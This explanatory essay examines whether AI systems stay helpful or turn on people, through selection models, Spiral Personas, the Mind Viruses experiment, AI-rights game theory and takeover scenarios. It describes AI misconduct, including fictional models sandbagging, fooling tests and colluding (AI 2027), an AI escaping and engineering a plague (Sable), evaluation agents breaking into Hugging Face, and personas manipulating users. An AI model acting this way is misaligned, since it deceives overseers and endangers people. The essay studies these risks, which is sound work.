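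Growth can have the same effect without any better technology, if people can repair only a limited number of copies. Suppose self-repair is worth 5% of what people's repair is worth to each copy. If the AI population grows fivefold and people's total capacity stays the same, each copy gets a fifth as much human repair, and self-repair is worth 25% of it. According to the table above, helping people is then no longer an advantage. This lasts only if the AI population can keep growing without people. Otherwise failures will shrink it again and people's repairs will regain their value.

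People might also stop choosing carefully. Finding out which systems are helpful takes effort, but everyone may share the benefits, so each person is better off leaving the work to others. About 71% of people would have to choose perfectly to reach the 85.5% threshold if the rest chose at random. A few careful people would therefore achieve nothing, so they have little reason to start.

This last argument is the weakest of the three. Lo and Zhao treat careful choosing as an inherited trait that spreads if careful people's numbers grow faster. But people can change their habits within a year, or pay a testing agency to choose for them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the outcome.

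Even a favourable result might not include enough helpful behaviour to keep the human population from shrinking. In the model, helpful behaviour increases the population and unhelpful behaviour reduces it. If helping does twice as much good as not helping does harm, and AI's influence keeps increasing as it comes to outnumber people, at least a third of its behaviour eventually has to be helpful. The 20% that perfect accuracy produced in the example would be too little.

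People have some protection if an AI population depends on them for all its repairs. When human numbers fall, fewer repairs get done, so the next failure shrinks the AI population and people can recover. If the AI population can do enough of its own repairs, it can keep growing while people die out. In one set of 1,000 simulations with self-repair, which differed only in when failures happened, people came out ahead in 52%.

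### Punishing variants that give nothing

Mohseni approaches selection from the side of punishment. Some AI variants leave people a share x_a of their resources, while others leave them nothing, and each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch an ungenerous variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The ungenerous variants spread whenever

σq < x_a

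Suppose generous variants give people a quarter of their own resources. If monitors catch 40% of the ungenerous variants and take half of what those have, the expected loss is 20%, so ungenerous variants still keep more than generous ones. If monitors catch 60%, the expected loss is 30% and the ungenerous variants die out. The more a helpful variant gives away, the stronger the sanctions have to be to protect it from competition.

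Sanctions weaken if the monitors are AI systems from the same population and the ungenerous ones don't report each other. With the 60% detection rate, the generous variants win only while fewer than a sixth of the systems are ungenerous. Above that share, too few honest monitors remain and the ungenerous variants take over.

Mohseni's condition is similar to the one for rewards in ordinary times. Each multiplies the amount at stake by a measure of how well people can tell the variants apart, and compares the result with what a variant loses by being helpful. Sanctions include any loss, so a customer sanctions a bad assistant by leaving it.

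Harsher penalties can't always make up for poor detection. In Lo and Zhao's example, evaluators misjudge one system in ten and restrict the copying of those they judge unhelpful. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and copying through channels that people don't control by 20%. Systems that genuinely help then spread fastest only if the penalty takes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Below that range, systems grow faster by accepting the penalty than by helping.

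Above that penalty, pretending to help works better than helping. If the penalty is 90%, helpful systems keep about 82% of full growth, because helping slows them down and evaluators sometimes punish them by mistake, while pretenders keep 85%. This can happen without any system intending to deceive, since systems that happen to look helpful leave more copies. If the evaluators misjudged only one system in twenty, however, even a total ban on the systems they judged unhelpful would favour genuine help. At least in this example, making the tests more accurate does more to favour genuine help than making the penalties harsher.

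### Mutualists, parasites and partners that were lost

In parasitism, unlike mutualism, only one partner gains, and the other is worse off than it would be alone. Both words describe a relationship's effects, so a friendly partner can be a parasite, and the same kind of organism can be harmless in one host and harmful in another.

Partners in nature protect a mutualism much as people do in these models, by choosing good partners and withholding benefits from bad ones. According to Mohseni, this works only if the other side needs those benefits.

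*Monocercomonoides* shows that a cell can lose its mitochondrion once it has another way to do the mitochondrion's work. In this analogy, the cell is the AI, the mitochondrion is people, and the cell's substitute for the mitochondrion is like self-repair in Lo and Zhao's formula.

One case of a cell losing its mitochondria doesn't show how often this happens, and most complex cells have kept theirs. Mohseni notes that most of the mitochondria's genes moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the cell control. These partnerships may therefore have lasted because one partner lost its independence.

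### Personas that users copied

The models can be compared with a case involving real AI systems from 2025, when some chatbot users began spreading AI personas. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched through hundreds or perhaps thousands of online accounts, mostly on Reddit. Beginning around April, many users reported that their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbots' personas talked constantly about their own self-awareness and about "the Spiral", a vague symbol of AI unity and growth, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. Most came from GPT-4o.

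Users copied the personas mainly through "seeds" and "spores". A seed is a short prompt that brings out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. About half of the few seeds that Lopez tried worked to some extent, even on GPT-5. A spore is a saved description of a particular persona that lets a user recreate it later or on another company's model. Users also posted long manifestos, many of them written by the personas, partly so that future models would learn from them.

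A persona that comforts one lonely person but never gets them to post a seed does not spread to other people. Selection therefore favours personas that users want to spread, and helping users is only one way to make them want to. Lopez judged most of the cases to be parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs. But the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one. The sample includes only people who posted in public, so it probably misses many who had a harmless private friendship with a persona.

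One reader objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that users who believe they are helping a conscious being in trouble are acting out of misguided altruism. To the reader, describing them as infected is like explaining Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's willingness doesn't matter, because an ant infected by a parasitic fungus might feel wonderful about it. Lopez is right by the biologists' definition, but anyone who wants to predict which personas will spread still has to know why people choose to spread them.

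*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's, argues that selection acts on the pattern of ideas and behaviour behind a persona, so a sincerely kind persona can belong to a pattern that harms people. It also predicts that the amount of harm will depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that depends on months of conversation with one user does better when that user stays well enough to keep coming back. One that spreads through training data needs the user only until the text carrying it is online. If AI systems pass a pattern directly to each other, harming people does not hinder its spread.

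The essay predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to its own way of spreading, and said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection. So far the signs are against the prediction. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (August 2026) still describes the same talk of consciousness, AI rights and the Spiral. It also reports that Lopez got similar behaviour from a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before these personas became common. Similar personas may therefore arise without being copied from one another.

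Sanctions had mixed success. Moderators of ordinary Reddit forums soon removed the personas' posts, but users responded by founding their own forums, much like the systems in Lo and Zhao's model that copy themselves through uncontrolled channels. Retiring GPT-4o had a larger effect. Lopez had estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, and TechRepublic reports that posts fell sharply after OpenAI removed the model in February 2026. About half of the accounts that Lopez had originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. A company can evidently suppress most of a lineage by withdrawing the model it depends on, but it can't reach users who have moved their personas elsewhere.

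### Ideas bred to spread among AI agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested selection more directly. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite instructions meant to make an AI agent adopt an idea and pass it on, and they scored each version by how well it spread. Some of the ideas were harmless, such as a deep love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. The researchers gave the instructions to one of six agents working on a shared programming project and let it message the others.

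In this experiment, harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales but not AI supremacy, while agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and some other models accepted both. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Nobody rewarded or punished the agents for what they spread, so their own resistance held the harmful ideas back, and that resistance presumably came from their training.

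Even a harmless idea did not help the person who wanted the software. In one run, the agents became so interested in whales that they started a project to preserve whale sounds. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that the most infectious instructions tended to contain the same language about consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever idea they spread. This language closely resembles that of the Spiral Personas, which is further evidence that those personas resemble one another partly because of how language models work.

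### Breeding by developers

Developers also choose which models to train, release and retire. Lo and Zhao admit that their model leaves out this kind of selection. Mohseni counts it as a sanction and accepts a comparison with domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce. Just as a breeder can favour a trait that would never survive in the wild, a company can keep an honest assistant in use even if a flattering one would attract more users.

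Developers can also change AI systems much faster than selection does in Lo and Zhao's model. In three of their simulations, a typical population took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to the behaviour that selection favoured, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. A developer can change an AI model's behaviour with one update, as OpenAI did several times with GPT-4o. For now, what developers train for probably matters far more than any slow advantage of one lineage over another, although selection among agents that copied themselves every few days could come closer to the speed of training.

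Developers may select for traits that aren't good for people. In the discussion of *Persona Parasitology*, a reader argued that a model trained to maximize engagement or approval could easily learn to produce vague spiritual talk, because some users respond strongly to it. If so, a company could unintentionally produce something like the Spiral Personas by rewarding conversations that kept people talking.

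Traits that depend on breeders can also disappear once the breeders lose control. In an example from Lo and Zhao, developers have established a fully helpful type of AI, and helping reduces its growth by 5%. If developers then stop restricting which systems multiply, and people support helpful and unhelpful systems alike, the helpful type falls to about 8% of its former size relative to a type that never helps within 50 cycles, or about one human generation.

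## Whether usefulness could be a step towards control

The free assistant in the thought experiment used its popularity to stay switched on, but it also spent its surplus on more computers. An AI that kept expanding this way could gain far more than survival. Its usefulness could protect it, because people hesitate to shut down something they rely on. It could help the AI grow, because customers bring in money and extend the service's reach. Or it could be temporary, with the AI serving people only until it can do without them.

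Evidence for insurance or growth isn't evidence that an AI will later dispense with people. GPT-4o's admirers kept it in ChatGPT for six more months, which gave it a little insurance but no money or power. ChatGPT's audience and advertising income have grown quickly, but OpenAI decides how to spend the money. To gain control through growth, an AI would have to decide how to spend what it earned. To dispense with people, it would also need power stations and factories that ran without them, and a reason to stop supporting them. Someone who thinks popular AI services are very hard to close can still think an AI is unlikely to dispense with people.

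### Yampolskiy's slow surrender

Roman Yampolskiy summarized this sequence on Joe Rogan's podcast in July 2025. Rogan said that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy replied that people wouldn't know if an AI did this, and that it wouldn't need to turn on them quickly. An AI "can just slowly become more useful", he said, until people "surrender control without ever voting on it", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI*.

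This answer combines two independent ideas. One is that an AI might be stronger than it seems and be waiting for the right time to act. The other is that people might hand decisions to an ordinary AI because it decides faster and better. Yampolskiy compared this handover to the way people stopped memorizing phone numbers once their phones stored them. He expects people to become a "biological bottleneck" that AI eventually shuts out of decisions.

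Control shifts to a system when its answer settles something and nobody checks it. A phone that stores numbers doesn't gain this kind of control, since it doesn't choose whom to ring. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even an AI that can only talk can gain it. Suppose a hospital manager follows 60% of an assistant's staffing advice in January and 98% in December. The assistant has no new formal powers, but it now decides almost every rota. A safety check in January would have missed this, because it would have measured the harm the advice could do while the manager still questioned it.

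Following advice can also give people more of what they want, as when a patient listens to a good doctor. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, therefore distinguishes deference from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. The hospital manager could regain influence by hiring a planner.

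Yampolskiy's claim is a plausible account of how people might hand over decisions, but it doesn't explain why they could never take them back. He bases that conclusion on a separate argument, that nobody could control a superintelligence indefinitely.

### Stories in which an AI waits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the waiting strategy the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An extract, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a scenario in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as their software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in isolation. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they release it, and it turns on them once it is strong enough. The safety trend was real, but all the systems behind it were too weak to gain by attacking anyone.

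*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes the same change in terms of trade. An agent that can't take what it wants may prefer to cooperate and trade, but once it is capable enough, it can get more in other ways. In the earlier comparison of trade with seizure, this happens when p, the chance that force succeeds, rises enough to make force the better choice.

Bostrom warns against assuming that the AI must be protecting itself. If it expected its makers to replace it with a system with a similar goal, it might deliberately malfunction so that they would trust the replacement more. A turn can also happen without any early deceit. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy starts by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

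*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, tells a longer story with two endings. In the ending where the race to build AI continues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its model Agent-4 is working against it, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

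In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it makes itself indispensable to senior officials. Losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. The following year it directs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories that soon make a million robots a month. American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to serve their own interests through a joint successor, Consensus-1. Most people live on a luxurious basic income, and a few niche industries still trade with the robots. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion.

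Consensus-1 doesn't attack as soon as it can manage without people. Independence removes one reason to keep them alive, but the AI attacks because it wants to use the places where they live. If its goals had required less space, the story might have ended with people living in comfortable retirement. The dates in AI 2027 are also less certain than its title suggests. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

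Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more violent story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic creates an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself and runs it in secret. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable's copies get money from scams and remote freelance jobs, using AI-generated video to pose as people in job interviews. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Sable could kill everyone with a virus, but its data centres would then stop running because no one would be left to maintain them.

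Sable designs a different virus, which causes a mild cold and then, about a month later, twelve kinds of cancer. Treating each patient takes an hour of AI computing, so people devote every available AI chip to running a version of Sable. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. Sable later makes itself superintelligent and builds tiny machines that can replace the whole human economy. People then die, either because Sable kills them or because its power plants make Earth too hot.

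Agent-5 increases people's dependence on AI by being very good at providing things they already wanted. Sable does so by creating the disease that makes its help necessary, which makes life without AI much worse. An AI could therefore become indispensable without offering anyone a good deal.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, also helped to write *AI 2027*. He expects companies to hand much of the economy to AI simply because it makes economic sense, so he finds the plague and the other twists unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are predicting only the ending and that the details are illustrations. A story can show that its steps fit together, but it provides no evidence that they are likely, and each extra step makes the whole sequence less probable.

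The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to the idea of a treacherous turn in 2016, arguing that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because keeping up lies soon becomes complicated. The Alignment Forum entry responds that many tasks reward general ability but few reward having exactly the goals a person has. Goertzel's argument also doesn't apply to the early behaviour of the AI that wants to please its sponsor, since that AI has nothing to hide until it thinks of the electrodes.

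Yampolskiy pointed out on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026 that people make treacherous turns too, as when employees steal data or spouses cheat. He thinks societies have coped because people are roughly equal in power and intelligence, so a group can restrain any one person. An AI far more capable than everyone else would escape that restraint. Several AIs of similar ability might restrain one another, but in the scenario *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems find it easier to make a deal at people's expense.

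### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI aimed to take it. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't work without people, which creates an incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. The researchers use "alignment" to describe how well whole societies serve people, as well as how well AI systems do.

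For more than a century, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, much of that money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and businesses would cater to them instead. Managers might prefer to keep people in charge, but a company that insisted on human decisions could lose to a faster rival.

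Governments might change in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has pushed governments to educate people and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its security would have less to fear from its citizens. The closest existing example Kulveit and colleagues give is states that live on oil revenue, which can depend less on their people.

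Solving one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. The payments prevent poverty, but they leave people depending for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. It doesn't help much if each AI system faithfully does what its user asks, because the users may be companies and governments competing to need fewer people.

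Oil states are useful evidence, but they still need human officials and soldiers, so a state run by AI might treat its citizens worse. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in many countries receive large benefits after they stop working, partly because they vote. These cases show that institutions can keep serving people whose labour they don't need, at least while other people still run them. Nobody has seen how long this would last if institutions needed hardly any human labour.

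Critics disagree about how serious the danger is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates this kind of loss as about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he describes gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

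### Barnett's case for a peaceful decline

Matthew Barnett objects to AI systems taking power by force. But he thinks it could be morally neutral or even good for people to lose most of their influence if AI systems gained power through lawful trade and people continued to live well. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* in 2024, he complained that "disempowerment" can describe a world where people receive less than 1% of all income but have a high standard of living.

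If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 1%, people would be ten times as rich as before. In a discussion of Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett compared this to the decline of the European aristocracy. Industrialists overtook the great landowners, but many landowners invested in industry and became richer, and few people today regret that the landowners lost power. Barnett also argues that if advanced AIs have minds as rich as ours, it would be wrong to deny them a share in shaping the future merely because they aren't biological.

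A tenfold rise in income might not protect people if the price of land rose a thousandfold, because someone living on that income could then afford only a hundredth as much land as before. Even landowners would have to rely on courts and police they no longer had much influence over. The aristocrats' successors were humans who wanted secure property for themselves, but an AI might not need the same laws, or might find it easier to ignore them.

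The aristocracy's decline wasn't entirely peaceful. One critic observed that Louis XVI was beheaded after trying to resist an assembly, and that British monarchs were then more willing to give up their powers. People might likewise give up power to AI "voluntarily" after seeing what happened to a country that refused.

Barnett would not call the transition peaceful if AIs later stole people's wealth or made Earth uninhabitable. This condition makes his moral conclusion easier to accept, but it doesn't establish how likely the transition is to stay peaceful. His hope for the AIs themselves also depends on their having experiences that matter, which he expects. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more limited defence of handing over decisions, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, so letting AI decide could be very good for them, but only if the AI is aligned.

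### Germany's generous prices

In his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, Albert Hirschman studied how a country can gain power by being a good customer. He examined Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Germany often paid more than the world price for their crops, but it usually paid into accounts that those countries could use only to buy German goods. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's.

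Hirschman argued that a country gains influence from its power to stop trading. That power is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to replace. Suppose Germany pays a farmer 130 for a load of wheat that would fetch 100 elsewhere, and finding another buyer costs 20. If Germany stops buying, the farmer loses 50. If Germany had paid only 100, the farmer would have lost 20. The generous price gives Germany more than twice as much leverage, and gives farmers a reason to ask their government to stay on good terms with Germany.

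A free assistant that was much better than its rivals could gain influence in the same way, even if none of its users were foolish or deceived. Each farmer was right to take the higher price, although together they made their country easier to pressure.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Bulgaria couldn't switch Germany off, whereas people can still switch off any AI system whose machines they control. Germany had one government that could decide to stop buying, while AI users can often choose between competing companies. An assistant that can't refuse requests can't withhold its services, so for now the company that runs it is in Germany's position. Germany also still needed food and raw materials, so its trade doesn't show what a stronger partner does once it needs nothing.

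Even in south-eastern Europe, trade did not bring Germany complete control. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance in 1941 but never declared war on the Soviet Union. Yugoslavia also traded heavily with Germany, but officers overthrew its government two days after it joined the alliance, and Germany invaded the following month. Hirschman's case is good evidence that generous trade can create influence, but much weaker evidence that trade is enough for control, since Germany used its army when influence failed.

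### Telling care from patience

An AI that helps people because it cares about them and a patient one that helps only for now will behave the same way while helping suits them both. Suppose a system is equally likely to be either, and that a caring system would pass a certain safety test 99% of the time and a patient one 98% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the system cares from 50% to about 50.3%. Repeating the test helps little if a patient system can recognize it each time.

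In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find worrying evidence that Agent-4 may be deceiving them, but the company's oversight committee can explain away each piece. Agent-4 recognizes tests because they are shorter and simpler than its normal work. It does some safety research better when the researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the task. Other tools detect that it is thinking about deception, but they also raise false alarms.

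Reading an AI's motives accurately might not be enough either, because the danger is in what it would want if it had more options, which it may not know itself. The sponsor's AI would honestly report that it wanted to make its sponsor happy. Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly describes a chatbot, Mink, that might sincerely believe it wants good conversations with people. Astral Codex Ten compares Mink to someone who has never heard of opioids and truthfully says they want only ordinary things.

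Real incidents can be just as hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. On The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy treated this as confirmation of his warnings that AI would escape confinement. The incident shows that agents can work together against their instructions, but they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is very different from serving people for years in order to replace them.

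Other observations could help to separate the claims about usefulness, though each has a possible innocent or misleading explanation.

| Observation | What it would support | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep postponing the shutdown of a faulty system because users would lose too much | Usefulness works as insurance | The officials are protecting the company |
| An AI decides how to spend what it earns, and buys more computing | Usefulness leads to growth | Its owner told it to expand |
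| AI services treat people worse wherever machines have replaced their labour | Usefulness is a temporary stage | The owners are cutting costs |
| A system helps its users to manage without it, even when this costs it money or influence | The system cares about its users | It is trying to win their trust |

The last observation is probably the most informative about a single system, because a patient AI would have to give up some of what it was waiting for. It would lose little by helping a user export a few files, but much more by teaching a hospital's doctors to work without it or helping engineers build a shutdown switch it couldn't disable. An AI company has its own reasons to discourage such help, so an AI that doesn't offer it might be following the company's instructions rather than pursuing its own goals.

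Testing for gradual disempowerment requires different evidence, because it could happen even if every AI were honest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. It would also help to compare governments that come to rely less on taxes from wages with similar governments that still rely on workers. If the first group spent less on schools or restricted protest more, that would support the theory. If they didn't, it would be some evidence that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them.

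None of these comparisons would reliably expose a patient AI. For example, people could fully automate one data centre and watch how the AI there treated the former staff. A patient AI would have good reason to treat them well as long as it still needed power stations and chip factories run by people.

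## Whether contracts, rights and spare capacity could keep the exchange fair

An AI that is biding its time behaves like one that cares about people for as long as serving them suits it, so arrangements that keep trade worthwhile with either kind would help. Some proposals would let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to lose from a fight. Others would make sure people could manage without any particular system, so that shutting one down would do less harm.

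### What the law allows now

An AI system is legally its owner's property. Suppose the free assistant offered to design a vaccine for a hospital in return for a month's use of the hospital's computers. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that the other party to such a deal could take the AI's work and refuse to give anything in return. Even if the hospital provided the computing time, the assistant's owner could keep it, forbid further deals or delete the assistant.

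Software can already make contracts on people's behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a program can agree to a deal that no human has read. The deal binds the person or company using the program, and the program gains no rights.

Legal personhood would let an AI system hold rights and duties in its own name, as a company does. Some states have passed laws ruling this out, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, declared AI systems nonsentient and barred them from owning property, managing companies and marrying. Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't depend on sentience, however, because companies can own property without being sentient.

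### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI whose goals differ from its owner's and which can anticipate what people will do. It might win a conflict but can't be sure of it. The owner would rather replace it with a system that serves the company better. The AI can foresee this, and it can't pursue its goals once it has been deleted.

They describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. For the AI, it means anything that would permanently stop people from getting in its way.

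| Without rights | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people are peaceful, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking whether or not people attack, and the same is true of people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

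Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A right not to be deleted can work as a remedy, but only with some payoffs. Suppose people still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better than they would by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, so no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People also give something up for as long as they honour such a right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will.

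### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make many small deals that courts can enforce. An AI might earn some computing time by designing one vaccine, then more by designing another. If either side cheated, the other could sue, and the loss would be small enough for a court to put right.

In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the trade, while deals can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring.

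| With rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Contracts are worth little to an AI that can't keep what it earns, so Salib and Goldstein's proposal includes property rights and the right to sue anyone who damages or destroys the AI. They would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves, because these rights could let the systems grow stronger quickly or hide how strong they had become. They leave open whether AI systems should have political rights, and observe that foreign companies can usually rely on their contracts without being able to vote.

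The figure of 1,667 deals is less reassuring than it looks, because the model counts a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series is worth 3,000 in total, which is less than the 5,000 that trade must exceed to be better than attacking. Trade can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal.

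A model that expects its owner to retire it has a similar reason to give little weight to future deals. OpenAI offered GPT-5 to developers for about sixteen months. At one deal a day, a model with that lifespan would earn about 1,460 from trade. The right not to be destroyed therefore matters more than its supporting role in the argument suggests, and it is probably the right an AI company would be least willing to grant.

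The model also assumes that an attacker's total is 5,000 however much it has already earned. In reality, an AI that had earned 6,000 might keep that and gain another 5,000 by attacking. The prospect of future trade should hold it back, so a long history of peaceful trade doesn't guarantee that the AI won't attack if it expects the trade to end soon.

Even with the numbers in the second table, peace isn't certain, because the AI should attack if it expects people to. If trade is worth 5,100 in total, the AI should attack when it thinks the chance of people attacking is above about 9%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AI systems rights early, while people could still easily force them to work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be a large sacrifice, which would make people's peaceful intentions easier to believe.

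Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human trade. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is good evidence that trade can make people more peaceful, but neither side in these cases could copy itself or expected to soon do all of the other's work.

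### An AI that needs nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain every AI. An AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself, and that gained nothing from their work, would have no reason to keep trading. In that case, they write, "we are dead either way," whether or not the AI has rights.

They think that, because of comparative advantage, AI would have to become extremely powerful to reach this point. In one of their examples, an AI that wants only to find prime numbers hires people to look after its servers, because controlling a repair robot would take chip time away from finding primes.

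The example works if the AI is short of chips, because it can then pay people with energy or medicines. If it is short of energy, the danger Noah Smith described returns, and Salib and Goldstein say the AI would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a capable AI would escape this shortage by inventing better power stations, but it might use the extra electricity to run more chips and soon run short again.

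Mohseni objects that trade becomes worth less as AI comes to need people less, until it is worth nothing. Salib and Goldstein's game can include this decline. If AI's growing independence made each deal worth 0.1% less than the one before, all the deals together would again be worth only 3,000. Mohseni agrees with Salib and Goldstein that rights eventually stop helping, but they disagree about how soon. That depends on the same facts about robots, chips and repairs that Cotra and Lee dispute.

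Laws might still protect people after trade stopped being worthwhile. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on retirement income from what they own. Mohseni replies that somebody would have to enforce that law against the AI. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on that AI's goodwill, and if the first AI obeyed because of its own design, that would be a form of alignment. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to do without any alignment, but an AI that reliably obeyed the law might be easier to build than one that cared about people.

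### Bargains that could still fail

Goldstein is less optimistic in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, which treats rapid growth in AI's power as one of the main reasons the two sides might fail to reach a bargain. *AI Rights for Human Safety* suggests that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. But a stronger AI could demand a larger share. People would then have reason to worry unless they expected their share to remain worth more than what they could get by halting development.

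Contracts also do little to correct poor information, since each side could still overestimate its chances of winning a war. Goldstein adds that people and AI may have trouble limiting a war once it starts. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or stay behind a river, because each has something similar to protect. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, so it would have nothing comparable to offer.

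Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast those abilities grow, and designing AI systems that analyse information as people do. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory or letting them take part in democratic politics. Territory would give them something to lose, but it would also give them a base that people did not control. Giving them votes would be difficult because an AI that could make a million copies of itself could outvote a city.

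### Wealth in AI hands

Property rights could also help an AI stop needing people. Premise 2 relies on the AI needing human consent, and property rights would remove much of that need because no human partner could close its bank account at will. An AI with its own money could rent servers, hire staff and eventually buy power stations.

An AI system's wealth could also grow for longer than a human lifetime. If AI systems owned 0.1% of the world's wealth and their holdings grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half the world's wealth after about 45 years.

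Salib and Goldstein reply that rights can increase the danger only if they turn an AI that people could still fight into one they couldn't. Without rights, they argue, a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict and make it more destructive. This argument depends on their starting assumption that both sides do best by attacking, and they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If people could have kept the AI under control for decades without conflict, giving it property could create a new danger.

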